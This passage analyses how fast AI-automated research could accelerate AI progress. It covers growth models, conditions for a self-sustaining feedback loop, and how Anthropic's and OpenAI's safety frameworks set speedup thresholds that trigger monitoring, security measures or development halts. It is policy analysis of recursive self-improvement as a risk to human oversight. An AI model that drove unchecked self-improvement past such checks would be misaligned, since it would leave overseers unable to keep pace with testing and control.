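Ho and Whitfill estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues use the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.39. Every doubling of A then makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31 times, as fast, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent doubling time of training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

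The table shows how much this depends on r. It keeps λ at 1.40 and gives the time for nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 127 percent | 11 years |
| 1 | 100 percent | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 85 percent | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 76 percent | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 63 percent | 12 months |

The evidence does not rule out the top row. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values well below 1. Chan and colleagues list reasons the estimates could be off in either direction. The data come from years when compute grew quickly, so some gains credited to better software may have needed the larger training runs, and r would be lower with compute held fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made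 after the main training run, which would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting authors on published papers, and the result depends on which neighboring fields they include.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labor more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with forecasters' assumptions about duplicated work and scarce experiment compute. With Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55 and the same r of 1.39, progress would still become ten times as fast, but it would take about 40 months instead of 17.

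Chan and colleagues' calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial speedup from full automation itself. If full automation first made progress five times as fast, everything afterwards would happen five times as fast, and the 17 months would shrink to about three and a half.

### Ten times the pace is not a multiplier of 10

The tenfold speedup in this model is measured against the pace at the start. By the time progress is ten times as fast, A has doubled about 8.5 times, and ideas have become so much harder to find that a laboratory with its original amount of research labor would have slowed to about 1/390 of its original pace. The progress multiplier, which compares the automated laboratory with the human-only one at that point, would therefore be about 3,900.

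In this model, the multiplier equals the historical speedup raised to the power r/(r−1). A tenfold speedup corresponds to a multiplier of 100 if r is 2, and a million if r is 1.2. The closer r is to 1, the more of the AI's work goes into making up for harder research. A forecaster who treated Chan and colleagues' factor of 10 as a progress multiplier and combined it with human-only years that already include diminishing returns would count those returns twice.

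The equation cannot hold indefinitely. If r stayed at 1.39, infinitely many doublings would occur in the two months after the tenfold speedup. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

The peak pace of progress depends heavily on how far away those limits are. Suppose r starts at 1.39 and falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the default limits in two other models. Epoch AI's GATE allows a 10,000-fold improvement in software efficiency over today, which they consider far too low, and Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillion-fold improvement. With a limit of 10,000, progress peaks at only twice its starting pace, after about a year. With a limit of a trillion, it peaks at six times its starting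 pace, after not quite two years. Neither case reaches a factor of 10, although the central estimate of r is the same as before.

Davidson's forecasts are more moderate than *AI 2027*'s. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his 2023 report gave a 65 percent chance that software progress alone would become explosive after full automation, raising effective compute between a hundredfold and a thousandfold in the median case before fading. In work unpublished as of April 2025, he estimated a 50 percent chance of fitting three years of normal AI progress into one. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, software would have to improve, on average, six times as fast during that year as it recently has.

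### When does the loop sustain itself?

Chan and colleagues' condition applies only after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues derive one that a company can check earlier, while people still do much of the work. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labor, training compute and all other outside inputs stopped growing. It would if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

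- The return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Research effort here combines staff, AI researchers and experiment compute.
- The increase in research effort from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- The number of ECI points that a company gains from better algorithms, per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

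Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They estimate the gain from better algorithms from the historical relation between ECI scores and training compute, in which a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm. The product of the return, this gain, and the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point exceeds 1 if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

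A model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 percent. If the return to research effort is 1, this eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15 percent, which is just enough to make the next model one point better. If a one-point gain raises research effort by less than 15 percent, each round adds less than the one before, and progress fades without outside inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineering was inconclusive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, or about 9 percent per point. Research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop was not yet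 sustaining itself.

The estimate of 9 percent is generous in two other ways. The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. They were also estimating their own productivity, while research effort includes compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold labor gain produces a research gain of about 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point.

The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain, though, and could be much lower. It assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year. At a factor of 10, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore holds only if algorithms improve by well below a factor of 10 per year, or if the 9 percent estimate is too high, which it probably is.

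Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without a survey. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how much a capability gain is worth compared with running more copies, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3. If a company spends 5 percent of its research budget on running AI researchers, the gain per point is about 1 percent. For the gain to reach 15 percent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget this way. No company has published this share, but a company that spends most of its budget on people and experiments seems unlikely to be close to a self-sustaining loop, unless it is spending far too little on AI researchers.

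The average since 2025 also hides the trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per ECI point to rise, because the newest models help with research much more than the early ones did. But even a fast-growing uplift can leave the loop dependent on growing compute. Suppose the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, while the ECI rises by 15 points a year. One more point then raises the uplift by about 6 percent at an uplift of 2, by 8 percent at 4, and never by more than 11 percent. The loop would then still depend on growing compute even if AI did nearly all the coding. If the doubling takes two months, as an uncorrected reading of Anthropic's surveys suggests, the gain per point passes 15 percent once the uplift exceeds about 2.3.

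### Spurts and slower loops

A company can also meet the condition for a while and then stop meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model that needs two kinds of algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each accounts for half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that half can't make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate, perhaps sharply, and then stall until AI learned to improve the other half. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new architectures.

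A forecaster who saw only the start of such a spurt might fit a rising multiplier to it and project the rise across the next several milestones. The multiplier would be real for the easy half of the work, but the human-only years needed to close the gap would be in the harder half.

Calculations with fixed compute leave out the economic loop, in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips make the next models better. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition for sustained acceleration, the contributions of the research loop and the economic loops must sum to more than 1. Their estimate of 9 percent per point puts the research loop at a little under 0.6. If one more ECI point also raised the company's spending on training compute by about 7 percent, the two together would reach 1, though neither could sustain acceleration alone. Investors have so far financed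 much of that spending, so it also depends on their expectations. The economic loop is slow, because new chip factories and data centers take years to build.

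## Using a multiplier as a safety threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised stronger safeguards once AI speeds up their research by a stated factor. To interpret that factor, a reader also needs to know what pace the company compares itself with, how long the speedup has to last, whether AI has to be the cause, and what the company must then do.

### Anthropic: twice the rate of progress

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to cross the company's threshold for automated research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated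 research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

To meet the policy's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

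Anthropic explains doubling in a footnote with an example in which a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, which is 81-fold.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026. That month's version asked whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The July revision addressed the case where AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because whatever is holding progress back might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold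 to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A high multiplier is therefore not enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. Suppose human researchers alone would have slowed to half their old pace and stayed there, and that AI makes progress 2, 3 and then 4 times as fast as theirs in three successive half-years. The actual pace is then 1, 1.5 and 2 times the old one, so Anthropic crosses its threshold a year after the multiplier first reached 2. This delay makes sense if the danger is speed, but less sense if the danger is that a company depends on AI systems for research that its staff can no longer do at the same pace.

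### OpenAI: a model generation in a fifth of the time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and the other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, that the model produces "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. This pace must be sustainable for several months.

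This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, has tiers for the loss of human control over AI, but none includes a speedup factor.

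| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's Critical threshold, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 2 | 5 |
| Compared with | Expected rate without significant AI help, and fastest rate observed without it | 2024 |
| How long it must last | No minimum, but further acceleration must seem likely | Several months |
| AI as the cause | Must plausibly account for a substantial part | The model must cause the improvement, with no test for this |
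| Other way to cross | Models could replace all research staff | Superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Main consequence | Security, monitoring and outside review, with delays in some cases | Halt to further development until safeguards are specified |

### After the threshold

Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development work, and test its models systematically for dangerous goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's unilateral commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. But Anthropic does promise an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

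Anthropic's firmer promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. But if a close competitor has weak safeguards, the policy requires no delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

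OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. Its framework requires the same halt at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the Astra case gives some idea of how the company might apply the rule to self-improvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold. The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other Astra and cyber-related workloads remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. A full halt over self-improvement would probably be harder to maintain than this partial pause, because the company would be giving up research at five times its 2024 pace.

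### How fast would staff have to work for a doubling?

Estimates of the serial labor acceleration that would double Anthropic's pace range from Kwa's 3.5 to about 40, implied by Anthropic's system card. Greenblatt's 5.3, in the Redwood Research essay, and the AI Futures Project's 8 lie in between.

As the table shows, most of the spread comes from the choice of what has to double and the choice of exponent on labor in Redwood Research's conversion formula.

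| What has to double | Progress multiplier needed | Labor exponent 0.7 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress alone | 2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10 |
| All AI progress, two thirds of it from algorithms | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| All AI progress, half of it from algorithms | 3 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 39 |

Anthropic's current policy settles the first choice because its example of a normal year includes growth in training compute, so the top row doesn't apply. The example gives compute and algorithms equal shares, as in the bottom row. If training compute still triples each year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach the 81-fold total. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress and requires a labor acceleration of 7.4, close to the AI Futures Project's figure of 8.

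The bottom right figure, 39, is almost the same as Anthropic's estimate, so a low labor exponent could explain the estimate. Anthropic has not published its method, and the match could be a coincidence. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the estimate. By his own formula, staff who worked 40 times as fast would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast. He suggests that Anthropic may be relying on an unpublished model, and he wants the company to publish it or show it to outside reviewers.

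Exaggerated answers in Anthropic's staff survey don't fully explain the gap. If the true acceleration in April was 1.55, as Greenblatt estimates, ten times that acceleration would still make overall progress 3.3 times as fast by his formula.

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute is 0.71 instead of 1, the middle column becomes 4.3, 7.7 and 13.5. At 0.5, no amount of labor acceleration would be enough for the lower two rows. A company that believed the elasticity was 0.5 could conclude that speeding up its staff with AI would never, on its own, take it across the threshold.

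These differences affect how much time a company thinks it has. Suppose its labor acceleration is 2 and the part above 1 doubles every five months. The company would reach 3.5 in about seven months, 5.3 in eleven, 7.4 in thirteen and 40 in 26 months. Kwa thinks reaching 3.5 basically requires AI to do more than 90 percent of coding. In July 2026 he thought it could happen within about a year.

### Should growth in compute count?

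Kwa's main objection to Anthropic's threshold is that growth in compute doesn't count toward it. Compute is tripling every year, and with an exponent of 0.45 this makes research input grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. Suppose that over the next two years compute grows eightfold and labor acceleration reaches 3.5. The formula gives 3.5^0.55 × 8^0.45, or about 2 × 2.55. Kwa concludes that AI research would be running 5.1 times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a factor of 2.

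The current policy is open to this objection. Anthropic compares its progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and a company that plans to buy more chips should expect faster progress from them. In Kwa's case, the expected pace rises 2.55-fold, so the actual pace has to rise 5.1-fold to be twice the expected pace. The policy also lists extra compute among the causes that don't count as automation.

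But 5.1 measures research effort, and the pace of progress would rise by much less. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort has roughly tripled every year to keep algorithms improving at a fairly steady rate. That trend implies a ninefold increase over two years, which is more than Kwa's fivefold increase, although Kwa's figure leaves out growth in staff.

Kwa's point is stronger as an argument about what a threshold should protect against. If models improve five times as fast, safety teams have to test them five times as fast, whether the cause is automation or a new data center. Anthropic excludes compute because it is looking for a feedback loop, and spending on chips can grow without one. A policy could have one limit for the speed of progress and another for the feedback loop.

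OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 treats compute differently. Extra chips would help the company meet the numerical part of its threshold if they let it produce a model generation in a fifth of the time. In Kwa's example, the same laboratory would have a counterfactual factor of 2 and a historical factor of 5 if ideas had not become harder to find. OpenAI's larger number therefore doesn't by itself make its threshold less cautious. But the framework requires the model to cause the improvement, and it gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of the chips.

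### Forecasting a threefold speedup

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute chose a factor of 3 for their forecasting question, which means a year's progress every four months. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the rate in Anthropic's example, during their reference period of 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow about 530,000-fold in two years to meet that factor. The two years have to end before 2029, so they can start no later than January 2027. By Redwood Research's formula, reaching a factor of 3 would require staff to work about 12 times as fast if algorithms supply two thirds of progress, and about 19 times as fast if they supply half.

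The question doesn't require AI to be the cause, but METR also asked its experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain abilities.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5 percent | 18 percent |
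| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some are much more skeptical |

Success on month-long projects brought the two groups' estimates close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised theirs. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

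The participants seem to have read the question in different ways. In their written reasoning, the experts generally took a threefold speedup to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR's descriptions of the speedup also differ. In its summary, METR describes it as making the progress of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. The formal question uses the pace from 2018 to 2024, which may have been different.

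The groups also disagreed about what a speedup would lead to. METR asked about events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. When told to assume a threefold or even a tenfold speedup, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. A limit on speed rests on the view that fast progress is dangerous in itself, and these forecasters disagreed about that more than about whether the speedup would happen. METR stresses that the results are only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

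### Leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator, meaning a sign that AI has an ability that should speed up research. It calls the fivefold speedup a lagging indicator, meaning a sign that research has already sped up.

Lagging indicators register a change only after it has happened. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI could make about three years of progress before meeting its condition. At a constant fivefold pace that would take a little over seven months, so the estimate either assumes that "several months" is fairly long or includes progress made while the pace was still rising. Even if "several months" meant four, OpenAI would have produced about four model generations, each as large an advance as o1 to o3. The post also criticizes the framework for not defining a generational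 improvement or explaining how to compare one with another. It proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

Testing whether AI can complete two-month tasks would replace a lagging indicator with a leading one, which could trigger too early. An AI could pass the test while scarce experiment compute kept research slow, and the company would then stop for a speedup that had not happened. AI could also speed up research greatly through a few narrow skills and never pass the test. Anthropic's policy covers both possibilities because either full replacement of its researchers or a doubled pace of research meets its threshold. The company can also act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

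OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on its own work, sorts the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs, which is also roughly the order in which a speedup should appear:

- **Inputs:** The median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62 percent more than in September.
- **Process:** Agents succeeded at an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.
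- **Outputs:** These are improvements in the models themselves, and they show up last.

The earlier a measurement comes, the less it says about speed. Spending on agents could rise because researchers give them work of little value.

One survey result in the update gives a rough check on the High threshold. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and their median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, its parallel labor acceleration is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Giving every researcher an assistant as valuable as a colleague would be an acceleration of 2, so by this measure OpenAI was close to its High threshold. It might already have crossed it, since an assistant engineer may be worth less than a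 researcher.

With the square-root rule for headcount, the headcount answer implies a progress multiplier of 1.15, and the compute answer implies 1.17. The agreement is reassuring, but both figures are far below the multiplier of about 2 that METR's review suggests for Anthropic. The gap may exist because researchers undervalue tools they have never had to do without, because the companies differ, or both.

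OpenAI has since proposed thresholds based on capability rather than speed. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, suggests that developers agree on capability levels and demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A company can measure perplexity as soon as it has trained a model, without estimating what people would have achieved alone, but perplexity misses gains from later stages of training.

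### How certain does a company have to be?

By November 2026, Anthropic was close enough to its threshold that the standard of proof mattered. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. A few days later, METR published its estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

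After a year of data, that interval extends both below and above 2. If future estimates have the same relative uncertainty, a company that acts as soon as it can't rule out a doubling would act at an estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits until it is confident of a doubling would act at about 2.5. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which the company would do, although the words "observe or expect" favor acting early. TheZvi thinks the evidence was sufficient long before METR's report and asks why forecasters needed the report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

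The policy is clearer about the cause, since AI's role only has to be plausible. Hyperdimensional mentions skeptics who think Anthropic's gains come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities. METR rejected that explanation in its review. Under the policy's wording, the skeptics would have to show that a large contribution from AI is implausible, which is much harder than showing that compute contributed.
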